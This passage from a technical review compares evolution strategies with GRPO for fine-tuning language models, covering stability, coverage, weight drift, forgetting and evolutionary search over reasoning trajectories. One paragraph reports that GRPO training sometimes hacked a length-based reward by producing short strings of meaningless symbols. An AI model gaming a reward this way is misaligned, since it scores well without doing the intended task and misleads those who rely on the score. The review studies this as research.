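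The extra randomness is a much smaller concern. Rank-1 noise triples the sampling variance for a 2-by-2 matrix but increases it by only 0.098% for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

Kaya and Hashemi also found a more efficient way to use the copies. EGGROLL tests every noise sample twice, once added and once subtracted. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests it once and compares the reward with the average reward of the other copies, as RLOO does with responses. The same number of evaluations covers twice as many directions, which halved the squared error of the estimate in Transformer blocks. LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal training time, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none. Nine of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. At 8 billion parameters, it gained 14.1 points on GSM8K and 8.4 on MATH-500.

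### Population size, normalisation and paired noise

In August 2026, Ba and colleagues reported that larger models need fewer copies. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with different population sizes. The table gives the smoothed training reward after 300 updates.

| Model | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
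| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

They count a population as sufficient if its result is within 0.01 of the result for 64 copies. By this standard, the smallest model needs 32 copies and the other two need 16. But the larger models had less to gain. Between updates 100 and 300, the 3-billion-parameter model's reward rose by only 0.007 even with 64 copies, so a margin of 0.01 is generous. With eight copies, its reward fell slightly over the same period. The results show that larger models in this range don't need larger populations, but they are weaker evidence that larger models need smaller ones.

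Ba and colleagues also found that training worked better with z-scored rewards than with raw ones. A month earlier, Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, had found the opposite for very small populations. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on two tasks, using two noise samples, each tested with both signs. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. With raw rewards, it never collapsed, and it improved in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K.

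One possible reason is that the two signs often tie. If both copies in a pair solve the same number of problems, the pair provides no signal. Cho and Han estimate the chance of this as

$$q\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}}$$

where $B$ is the number of problems, $p$ is the model's accuracy and $\rho$ measures how far the two copies succeed on the same problems. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 problems, the formula gives 0.186 and the measured rate was 0.19. Both pairs would then tie in only 3.6% of updates, which is too rare to explain the collapse.

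Cho and Han blame the normalisation for the collapse. The z-scores of two unequal numbers are always +1 and −1, whether they differ by one problem or by eight. Normalised updates therefore stay the same size when the scores contain little information, while raw updates shrink. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate that effect. At their settings a typical raw difference is about 0.13, so normalising made the steps roughly seven times larger at the same learning rate, and a lower rate might also have prevented the collapse. Subtracting the mean can also reverse a sign. If the raw differences for the two pairs are 0.1 and 0.2, both in favour of the added noise, the first becomes −1, and the update moves against a change that helped.

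With 30 copies, z-scores preserve the relative sizes of the differences, so the two findings needn't conflict. Z-scoring seems safe at the population sizes most researchers use, but risky with only two or three samples.

Two-point estimation, which tests the same noise with both signs, improved neither training reward nor performance on held-out problems in Ba and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. Subtracting one score from the other should cancel whatever affects both copies of the model, such as an unusually hard batch. This works well when a model classifies fixed text, because both copies read the same words. In reasoning, a single different token early on can make the two responses diverge, so their scores have less in common to cancel. Each pair still requires two evaluations to test one direction, a requirement that LOO-ROLL removes.

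## Whether evolution strategies train more stably than GRPO

"Stable" training can mean four measurable things: runs that differ only in their random seed end with similar results, the method works across a reasonable range of values for hyperparameters such as the learning rate or noise size, reward doesn't suddenly fall and stay down, and the model keeps its entropy and coverage. Qiu and colleagues list improved training stability among the advantages of ES, but the evidence is strongest for coverage and almost absent for training collapse, because the published comparisons don't report GRPO runs that collapsed.

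### The disagreement over Countdown

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on the number puzzle Countdown, using 200 training problems and 2,000 test problems. ES and the reinforcement-learning methods each used about three million responses. The researchers ran GRPO in two software libraries, GRPO-Zero and verl, and the GRPO-Zero column shows the better result from two group sizes.

| Model | Before training | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (verl) | Dr. GRPO (verl) | ES |
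|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 54.2% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 46.9% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

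ES scored highest on every model. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 60.5%, which was 28 points above GRPO-Zero (32.5%) and 16.7 points above Dr. GRPO in verl. On the smallest model, it led Dr. GRPO by less than one point.

Qiu and colleagues used one hyperparameter setting for ES on all seven models. For GRPO-Zero, they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient on each model and kept the best. But the choice of library could matter more than this tuning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, tuned GRPO-Zero barely learned, while the verl library with its default settings reached 13.0%. Success with one ES setting on one task also doesn't show how far a developer could change that setting before training failed.

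Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different result with the same ES algorithm. They compared it with GRPO in verl on Countdown and three mathematics datasets, using two small models. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, where ES scored 55.2% and GRPO 53.8%. Both studies trained the same two models on Countdown:

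| Model | Study | GRPO (verl) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 27.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

The two studies differ mostly in their GRPO results. On the Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO scored more than twice as high for Abdi and colleagues. On the Qwen model, both methods scored higher for Abdi and colleagues, GRPO by 29 points and ES by 16. Some of that shared improvement may come from the prompt, since they found that Qwen's standard chat template raised accuracy in this case.

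They suggest that differences in GRPO implementation, hyperparameters or evaluation may explain this, but didn't test which one mattered. Their GRPO runs used 30 responses per problem instead of eight, and made six or seven updates on each batch. They also report the highest validation accuracy a run reached, whereas Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of a fixed budget. A run that peaked and then declined would look better by the first measure. For the same reason, the scores from Abdi and colleagues are weak evidence about stability.

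Other results also suggest that the GRPO baselines of Qiu and colleagues were weak. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached a reward of 0.57 on Countdown in 250 steps, with the reward based mostly on accuracy. Hoy and colleagues found that ES matched or exceeded GRPO on four tasks. Their result favors ES more than that of Abdi and colleagues, but shows a smaller advantage than Qiu and colleagues reported.

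Even in the original study, ES had no lead in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES and compared it with published models. Across five benchmarks, their best ES checkpoint averaged 48.3% and Oat-Zero, trained with Dr. GRPO, averaged 49.6%. They had chosen the ES checkpoints partly by their scores on those same benchmarks, so the ES figure is probably a little high. ES seems to be roughly as accurate as well-configured GRPO, with the more accurate method depending on the task and setup.

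### Variation between runs

The evidence that ES gives more consistent results comes from a task that requires little reasoning. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with a reward based only on how close the response's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They trained on two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly, and tested on eight others. They ran each configuration with four random seeds.

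The final reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.004 and 0.008 for the two ES configurations and between 0.038 and 0.062 for the four GRPO ones. Qiu and colleagues say GRPO's was 15.5 times as high, which compares the most variable GRPO configuration with the least variable ES one. Even the closest pair differs by a factor of about 4.8. If the two methods really varied equally and rewards were normally distributed, four runs of each would produce a ratio that large less than one time in twenty.

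GRPO also sometimes hacked the reward, scoring well without doing the intended task. With a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01, some responses were short strings of meaningless symbols. ES didn't do this, even without a KL penalty. However, GRPO learned the task well only at a learning rate of 0.000005, five times the rate in its verl Countdown runs. Below about two-thirds of that rate, its rewards stayed close to the original model's. Some of GRPO's variation may therefore come from the high learning rate and the unusual task.

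No comparable measurement exists for reasoning. Abdi and colleagues warn that ES itself varies a lot with a population of 30 and that a larger population would make their results more reliable. The two coverage studies below give one result for each setting, so differences of about a point could come from the choice of seed.

### Entropy and coverage with equal computation

Ba and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of coverage, giving ES and GRPO the same estimated amount of computation. A GRPO response takes about four times as much computation as an ES one, because GRPO also runs a reference model and backpropagates. They therefore tested 32 noisy copies of the model on each problem with ES and sampled eight responses with GRPO. By this accounting, Qiu and colleagues, who matched the number of responses, gave GRPO three to four times as much computation as ES. Equal computation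 needn't mean equal training time, since ES has to generate four times as much text.

In the easier of two settings, Ba and colleagues trained three models for two passes through GSM8K. They sampled 32 responses to each problem in six benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, science, question answering, Countdown and programming. In the harder setting, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already reasons at length, for one pass through the DeepScaleR mathematics problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

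| Model | Pass@1: before | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

On all four models, GRPO had the best pass@1 and ES had the best pass@32. In the easier setting, GRPO fell below the original model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, while ES did so in five. Ba and colleagues conclude that ES improves both accuracy and coverage, but on Qwen2.5-7B it lowered average pass@1 by half a point and accuracy on GSM8K, the training task, from 91.8% to 91.0%.

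The harder setting is weaker evidence for ES. GRPO's pass@32 also exceeded the original model's in that setting, and ES beat GRPO by only 0.9 points. Two of the four benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either set moves the average by 0.8 points. Ba and colleagues also used a released GRPO checkpoint instead of training their own, so the two runs may have differed in more than the algorithm.

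Ba and colleagues also tracked token entropy on GPQA, a science benchmark that wasn't part of the training, while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and stayed nearly flat under ES. This is direct evidence that ES can avoid entropy collapse, but it comes from one model and one pair of runs.

A simpler explanation for the better coverage is that ES had learned less. On GSM8K, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 7.8 points and ES by 2.9. In Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH run, most of GRPO's loss of coverage came late, after most of the accuracy gain. If GRPO training had stopped at ES's level of accuracy, the model might have kept nearly all of its coverage. Comparing ES and GRPO checkpoints with equal pass@1 would test this.

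Ba and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the variety within the population. If one noisy copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, one sample from each gives a 91% chance of at least one correct answer, while two samples from a single model with a 50% success rate give 75%. In general, sampling once from each copy is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as taking the same number of samples from one model with the same average success rate.

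However, ES training produces a single model and discards the copies. Ba and colleagues prove that the updated model can inherit the population's advantage if its success probabilities are close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies. If the mixture's pass@32 is one percentage point higher than the old model's, the proof applies only if the average KL divergence between the mixture's success probabilities and the updated model's is below 0.0000002 nats, which is a very strict requirement. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they don't report measuring the divergence, so the proof shows how ES could preserve coverage, but not that it does so in this way.

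Another experiment split the same number of updates between ES and GRPO. In the harder setting, ES followed by GRPO reached a pass@1 of 52.3, close to that of GRPO alone, and a pass@32 of 79.2, slightly above that of ES alone. But on Llama-3.2-3B the same order gave a pass@32 of 76.5, lower than GRPO alone, so the combination isn't reliable.

### Coverage in larger models

In *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They work at the same laboratory as the lead developers of the ES method. For GSM8K, they trained six Qwen models with ES and with GRPO. GRPO was usually ahead with one attempt per problem, the two methods were about equal with two, and ES led with more than two. With enough attempts, the original Qwen2.5 models overtook their GRPO versions but not their ES versions.

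For the harder MATH dataset, they trained three larger models with ES and compared them with other groups' published reinforcement-learning models. ES had better coverage on all three benchmarks at 7 and 14 billion parameters. At 32 billion, it was clearly ahead only on Minerva and roughly level on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able to solve during training and those it became unable to solve. These numbers are too small to be totals of individual answers, so a problem evidently counted as solved if any sampled response was correct.

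| Benchmark | Gained with ES | Gained with Oat-Zero | Lost with ES | Lost with Oat-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

In total, ES gained 84 problems and lost 24, while Oat-Zero gained 52 and lost 106. This is the best evidence against the idea that ES keeps its coverage only by learning less, because a model that had hardly changed wouldn't gain more problems than Oat-Zero. Some gains and losses must be luck, since chance affects whether a model solves a problem it rarely gets right, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Oat-Zero came from a separate project, so differences in the training recipe could explain part of the gap.

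The two models also failed differently. Hayes and colleagues computed the entropy of each model's final answers on the problems it had lost. For more than a quarter of Oat-Zero's losses, the entropy was close to zero, meaning that the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied. This variety didn't come only from extra mistakes, because ES also did better in the three model and benchmark combinations they plot when only the most common of a model's many answers was graded.

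### Whether repaired GRPO would close the gap

None of these studies compares ES with GRPO that uses Clip-Higher, KL-Cov or another of the main fixes for entropy collapse, and such a comparison may not exist yet. Ba and colleagues used a clip range of 0.2 for GRPO, as did Hayes and colleagues in their GSM8K runs, which also had no KL penalty. *CE-GPPO* (2025), a paper on clipping, uses 0.2 on both sides for plain GRPO, so these baselines lack Clip-Higher.

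Hayes and colleagues argue that repairs such as Clip-Higher and resetting the reference model add hyperparameters that are hard to tune, without resolving the conflict between policy gradients and variety. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and ES has its own hyperparameters.

Entropy repairs could plausibly be enough for GRPO to match the coverage of ES. In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, ES led GRPO at pass@32 by 0.9 to 3.4 points. When Deng, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, four entropy repairs raised pass@32 by 5.9 to 13.4 points over plain GRPO. The competition problems used by Deng, Yan and colleagues left more room for improvement, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But these gains make it risky to conclude that ES has better coverage than the best available version of GRPO.

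### Which GRPO failures evolution strategies escape

ES avoids training-inference mismatch because it needs no second set of token probabilities. It also optimises the model on the same kind of software that users will run. Rounding can still interfere, because BF16 is so coarse that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to a weight of 1.5 nearly always leaves the weight unchanged. Abdi and colleagues found that switching ES from BF16 to FP16 improved accuracy on some tasks.

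Likelihood displacement, where GRPO's updates against wrong responses make similar correct ones less likely, should also be less of a problem with ES. ES tries a change to the weights and measures its total effect on the reward, so a change that fixes one answer but breaks two others lowers the score. With greedy decoding, though, ES can't detect a correct response becoming less likely until the model's answer changes.

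Neither advantage has been properly tested. GRPO's worst collapses have involved long responses, mixture-of-experts models or search agents. These comparisons used dense models on tasks without tools, often with responses limited to 512 or 2,048 tokens, and GRPO was also fairly safe from collapse under those conditions.

It is less clear whether ES escapes entropy collapse because it avoids backpropagation or for some other reason. In the run where Ba and colleagues measured entropy, the noisy copies used greedy decoding, which doesn't directly reward certainty. If the copies instead sample their responses, the average reward depends on the full distribution, as it does in GRPO. ES then estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the same objective, which should create some of the same pressure towards certainty. Ba and colleagues did use sampling in their harder setting, at temperature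 0.6, but they don't report entropy for that run. Measuring entropy in ES with and without greedy decoding would show whether the decoding method or the lack of backpropagation prevents collapse.

Equal scores can also stop ES from updating the weights, because every z-score is zero when all copies have the same average reward. This rarely happens with a batch of 64 problems, since one problem on which the copies differ is enough to make their averages differ. But a problem that every copy solves, or every copy fails, adds the same amount to each score and so has no effect on the update, just as in GRPO.

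ES also gives much less weight than GRPO to rare successes. Suppose a batch contains 20 problems that each copy solves half the time, independently, and one hard problem that only one of 32 copies solves. The copies' total scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 problems, so the rare success raises that copy's z-score by only about 0.45. In GRPO, one correct response in a group of 32 gets an advantage of 5.57, regardless of the other problems. *DART-ES* (2026) tries to fix this by weighting problems according to how many copies solve them and repeating those that are rarely solved. It improved on standard ES in mathematics, and also worked for instruction tuning and programming.

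ES has its own failure modes. Ba and colleagues warn that too much noise can destabilise training and make performance collapse, while too little can leave the search stuck near a local optimum. Using too few copies can also cause a decline. With eight copies, the reward of Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 0.478 at update 100 to 0.442 at update 300, while with 32 copies it kept rising. This may be explained by the formula from Dailey and colleagues, in which z-scoring keeps the updates about the same length. As the slope of the reward flattens, the gain from each update shrinks, but the damage from its random part doesn't. Using more copies or a smaller step size reduces that damage, so ES still needs some tuning to stay stable.

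## Weight drift and forgetting under evolution strategies

In published comparisons with about 30 noisy copies of the model, ES moved the weights between 40 and 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. Most of this movement, called weight drift, comes from noise that doesn't average out in each update and is unrelated to the task. Changes that don't affect performance on the training task can still damage the model's other abilities, which is called forgetting. The first study of forgetting found it under ES but not under GRPO. Later studies found that it depends on the task and the settings, and that using more copies or pulling the weights back towards their starting values can prevent most of it.

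### How the noise adds up

Consider a single weight that has no effect on the reward. In each of the $N$ copies, its noise is a standard normal number unrelated to that copy's score. The update is $\alpha/N$ times the sum of these numbers weighted by the copies' z-scores, whose squares always sum to $N$. The weight's change therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\times N=\frac{\alpha^2}{N}$$

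The next update draws fresh noise, so the variances add up. After $T$ updates the variance is $\alpha^2T/N$. Summing over $d$ such weights gives the expected squared distance from the starting point, which Hoy and colleagues derive as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

This is a random walk. Four times as many updates or weights double the distance, and four times as many copies halve it.

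With their model's 4.02 billion weights, an $\alpha$ of 0.00075 and 30 copies, each update adds 75.4 to the squared distance, which accounts for the model moving about 87 in 100 updates. The distance is large because the model has so many weights, although a typical weight had changed by only 0.0014. The useful part of each update is at most $\alpha$ long on average, so over 100 updates it would have added up to no more than 0.075 even if it had pointed the same way every time.

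Hoy and colleagues later extended training to 500 updates on a Qwen model and a Llama model. The squared distance grew almost linearly, 3.6% more slowly than the formula predicts for Qwen and 2.4% faster for Llama. If successive updates had pointed in similar directions, its growth would have accelerated.

GRPO's gradient is noisy too, but the noise comes from the sampled responses, so it mostly affects directions that change the probability of those responses. In the same comparison, GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps. This may be partly because its learning rate fell steadily during training, while the ES step size stayed constant. Z-scoring also keeps ES weights drifting when there is nothing left to learn.

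### The first forgetting experiment

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown problems, once with ES and once with GRPO. During training, they also tested the model on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which it picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. ES came close to its best Countdown accuracy by about update 200. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, and by update 500 it was about 10% below its best level, whereas under GRPO it stayed stable.

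By then the ES model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO model's. GRPO had left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values, while ES had changed nearly all of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and density of the ES changes. Adding noise to every weight produces both, so these are one finding.

The evidence that drift caused the forgetting is only a correlation. Both grew with the number of updates, as would anything else that training changes gradually. GRPO also had a KL penalty that kept it near the original model, while ES had none. The experiment covers one model, one training task and one held-out benchmark, and Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that a single benchmark can't capture everything a model might lose.

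### Similar accuracy from very different weights

Hoy and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty, which makes the comparison fairer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn, with 200 examples of each: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short texts). ES made 100 updates per task. The two methods were about equally accurate on the individual tasks, although ES used 3.7 times as much computation. After each task, the researchers tested the model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

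| Latest training task | Distance, ES | Distance, GRPO | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| BoolQ | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

The ES model lost general knowledge at every stage but got better at following instructions, gaining 2.2 points on IFEval, where GRPO lost 1.3. ES also forgot some of what it had just learned. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% after the first stage to 64.9% after the last, averaged over three runs that differed widely. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. GRPO kept its Countdown accuracy with both models. ES forgot considerably more with 300 updates per task.

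The two methods' weight changes were almost at right angles to each other, but when Hoy and colleagues blended the two trained models' weights in various proportions, accuracy on the trained tasks never dropped sharply. Most of the distance between the models must therefore lie in directions that hardly affect those tasks. A direction that makes no difference to Countdown can still matter for chemistry or general knowledge.

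Moving the trained model further along the overall direction of its weight change under ES damaged MMLU and IFEval scores about as quickly as moving it in a random direction. Moving it the same distance along GRPO's direction damaged them faster. Distance alone is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, since GRPO's short moves go in more sensitive directions.

### The case that drift is mostly harmless

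In August 2026, Ba and colleagues argued that large drift needn't cause forgetting. Their ES models also drifted 40.7 to 44.1 times as far as their GRPO models. But after training on GSM8K, the three models' average accuracy on five other tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points. After training on DeepScaleR, a fourth model gained an average of 1.1 points across four non-mathematical tasks. Ba and colleagues think Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set.

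One experiment tested which weight changes mattered by restoring the original values of the weights that had changed least and then testing the model again. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the first three models and on MATH500 for the last.

| Model | Before training | Full ES | Smallest 78% or so undone | Smallest 93% or so undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
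| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.9% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

Undoing about 78% of the changes had little effect on accuracy, but undoing about 93% erased four-fifths of the Llama model's gain. Qwen2.5-7B had not gained accuracy to begin with. Ba and colleagues conclude that the benefits of ES come from a small subset of larger changes.

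The test reveals less about drift than it seems to, because the smallest changes contribute little to the total distance. Undoing the smallest changes, about 78% of the total, left the first three models 83% as far from their starting points as before. A pure random walk gives the same figure, because its changes follow a bell curve, with many small values and a few large ones. The pattern of sizes is therefore not evidence that ES has picked out important weights. Undoing the same share of changes at random would show whether the large ones are special.

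### Noise or overfitting

The overfitting explanation is less well supported than the held-out results, because Ba and colleagues didn't test it directly by repeating the Countdown experiment with more training problems. Their runs also used half the step size of Abdi and colleagues' runs, and their GSM8K runs made fewer than half as many updates. Both differences reduce drift. The table uses the random-walk formula to estimate how far a typical weight moved in each experiment.

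| Experiment | Updates | Step size | Typical change per weight | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | about 230 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points, five tasks |
| Ba and colleagues, DeepScaleR | about 630 | 0.00025 | 0.0011 | +1.1 points, four tasks |
| Hoy and colleagues, first task | 100 | 0.00075 | 0.0014 | −0.5 points, MMLU |
| Abdi and colleagues | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | about 10% below its best, HellaSwag |
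| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 400 | 0.00075 | 0.0027 | −3.7 points, MMLU |

Clear losses appear only in the two experiments with the most drift. This suggests that Ba and colleagues may have avoided forgetting because their weights drifted less, regardless of the size of their training set, but the models and benchmarks differ too much to be sure.

Overfitting should also hurt accuracy on new problems of the same kind, but in Abdi and colleagues' experiments, Countdown accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task and saw no overfitting on any of their four tasks, yet MMLU accuracy still declined.

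The most direct evidence comes from *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works at the laboratory that developed the ES method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 Countdown problems and changed only the population size. With a population of 30, average accuracy on six other tasks fell by 5.2 points over three runs. With 128 it fell by 0.6, and with 256 it rose by 0.3. The larger populations also learned Countdown slightly better. A larger population optimises the same reward more precisely, which would be unlikely to fix overfitting to the 200 problems but should shrink a random walk in the weights.

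Forgetting depends on the training task as well as on noise. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained on 200 examples from GSM8K or from ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, ES caused no pronounced average loss even with 30 copies. Ba and colleagues' good results after GSM8K training may therefore be due as much to the choice of task as to the larger training set. Training on ProofWriter with GRPO also caused forgetting, badly damaging GSM8K accuracy despite a KL penalty. Across a range of models and tasks, the median change in other abilities was −2.5 points for ES with 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO.

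Ba and colleagues are right that a model can drift far without losing much ability, but they haven't shown that overfitting caused the earlier losses. They also warn that ES may preserve some abilities and not others, and they are cautious about models that must adapt repeatedly. Hoy and colleagues came closest to testing repeated adaptation with a sequence of four tasks, on which ES did worse than GRPO.

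### Limiting the drift

The simplest remedies are to stop earlier or to use more copies, but 128 copies cost more than four times as much per update as 30. Schweighofer and colleagues propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly back towards their starting values $\theta_0$ after every update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

With $\lambda = 10$ and the usual step size of 0.0005, each update removes 0.5% of the accumulated change, and therefore about 1% of the squared distance. The drift stops growing once that 1% equals the squared distance one update adds, which happens at the distance plain ES covers in about 100 updates. The weights can stay further out along directions that affect the reward, because new updates keep pushing them that way. In practice, the distance settled near that of a run with 128 copies.

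Anchoring cut the average loss on other tasks from 5.2 points to 1.0 and added only 1–2% to the running time. The gain on Countdown fell slightly, from 45.3 points to 43.8. A version that subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's change, instead of a fixed share, did about as well. Weak anchoring didn't prevent most of the forgetting, and very strong anchoring kept the model from learning Countdown. The anchored models were still more than ten times as far from their starting points as GRPO models, which is further evidence that the gap in distance between the two methods doesn't measure forgetting.

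Schweighofer and colleagues also argue that forgetting under ES is usually temporary. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by eight points over 300 updates and then recovered completely. But across the three runs with 30 copies, final accuracy averaged 8.2 points below the starting level, with a standard deviation of 9.0. At least one run must have ended more than eight points down, so a developer can't count on recovery.

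Cognizant, the company that runs the laboratory, makes a stronger claim. Its *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) describes forgetting as largely dealt with for reasoning tasks whose answers can be checked, but leaves the effect on safety-related behaviour for later work. That claim is premature because the anchoring experiments trained each model on only one task. With a sequence of tasks, it isn't obvious where to put the anchor. If it stays at the original weights, it also pulls against what the model learned from earlier tasks, and the reward for the current task does not counteract that pull. If the pull removes 0.5% of an earlier change at each update, only 8% of the change remains after 500 updates. Moving the anchor after each task would avoid this but let the noise accumulate from one task to the next.

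Changing fewer weights would also reduce drift. At the same step size, training 10 million weights instead of four billion would cut the distance drifted by a factor of 20. Ba and colleagues suggest studying such parameter-efficient updates. The low-rank noise in EGGROLL doesn't reduce drift this way, because it still changes every weight in a matrix and the random parts of successive updates still add up.

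*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) introduces another option, Subspace Tuning, which prevents training from changing the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. It nearly eliminated forgetting in large models during supervised training and self-distillation, but those results do not cover ES. Ordinary supervised training concentrates its changes in those strong directions, whereas ES noise is spread equally across all directions. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, protecting the strongest 100 directions would block less than 5% of the noise, so it would help ES only if that small part caused most of the forgetting.

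## Evolutionary search over reasoning trajectories with a fixed model

Trajectory search uses extra computation on one question at a time without changing the model's weights. The model writes several candidate solutions, a program or the model itself judges which are better, and the model combines and revises those into new candidates. After some number of rounds, the search returns one answer. Because the weights stay fixed, failures caused by weight updates, such as likelihood displacement, can't happen. However, the candidates can still become near-copies of one another, which resembles entropy collapse.

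### Mind Evolution: search with an exact scorer

Mind Evolution, which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, has all the parts of a classical evolutionary algorithm. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, tested it on planning problems, such as arranging a five-day trip within a budget. A program can check a plan like this even when writing one is hard. Their scorer subtracts points for each broken constraint, so a perfect travel plan scores zero, and it also describes the problems in words. The search runs as follows:

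1. The model writes five plans and revises each one three times, which gives 20 candidates. For each revision it first plays a critic, who reads the scorer's comments and suggests corrections, and then an author, who writes a new plan.
2. The search picks up to five parents at random, favouring high scores. The chance of picking a plan with score $s$ is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$. If $\tau$ = 1, a plan scoring −1 is 7.4 times as likely to become a parent as one scoring −3.
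3. The critic and author write a new plan from the parents and revise it three times. Five such conversations add 20 candidates. Each has a one-in-six chance of starting without parents, which brings in fresh plans.
4. Four separate subpopulations, called islands, evolve in this way. After each generation, an island copies its five best plans to the next island.
5. Every three generations, the search clears the two islands with the lowest average scores. The model refills them with five of the 15 best plans overall, choosing ones that differ from each other.

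The search produces at most 800 candidates over ten generations on four islands, and for travel and trip planning it stops as soon as a plan satisfies every constraint. The table gives success rates with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now a very old model. All the methods used the same scorer.

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Meeting planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
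| Up to 800 independent attempts | 55.6% | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| Ten plans, each revised for up to 80 turns | 82.8% | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 96.2% | 85.0% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because those runs had the same critic and comments as Mind Evolution but never combined plans. Mind Evolution beat them by 13 to 23 points and needed fewer model calls on all three tasks.

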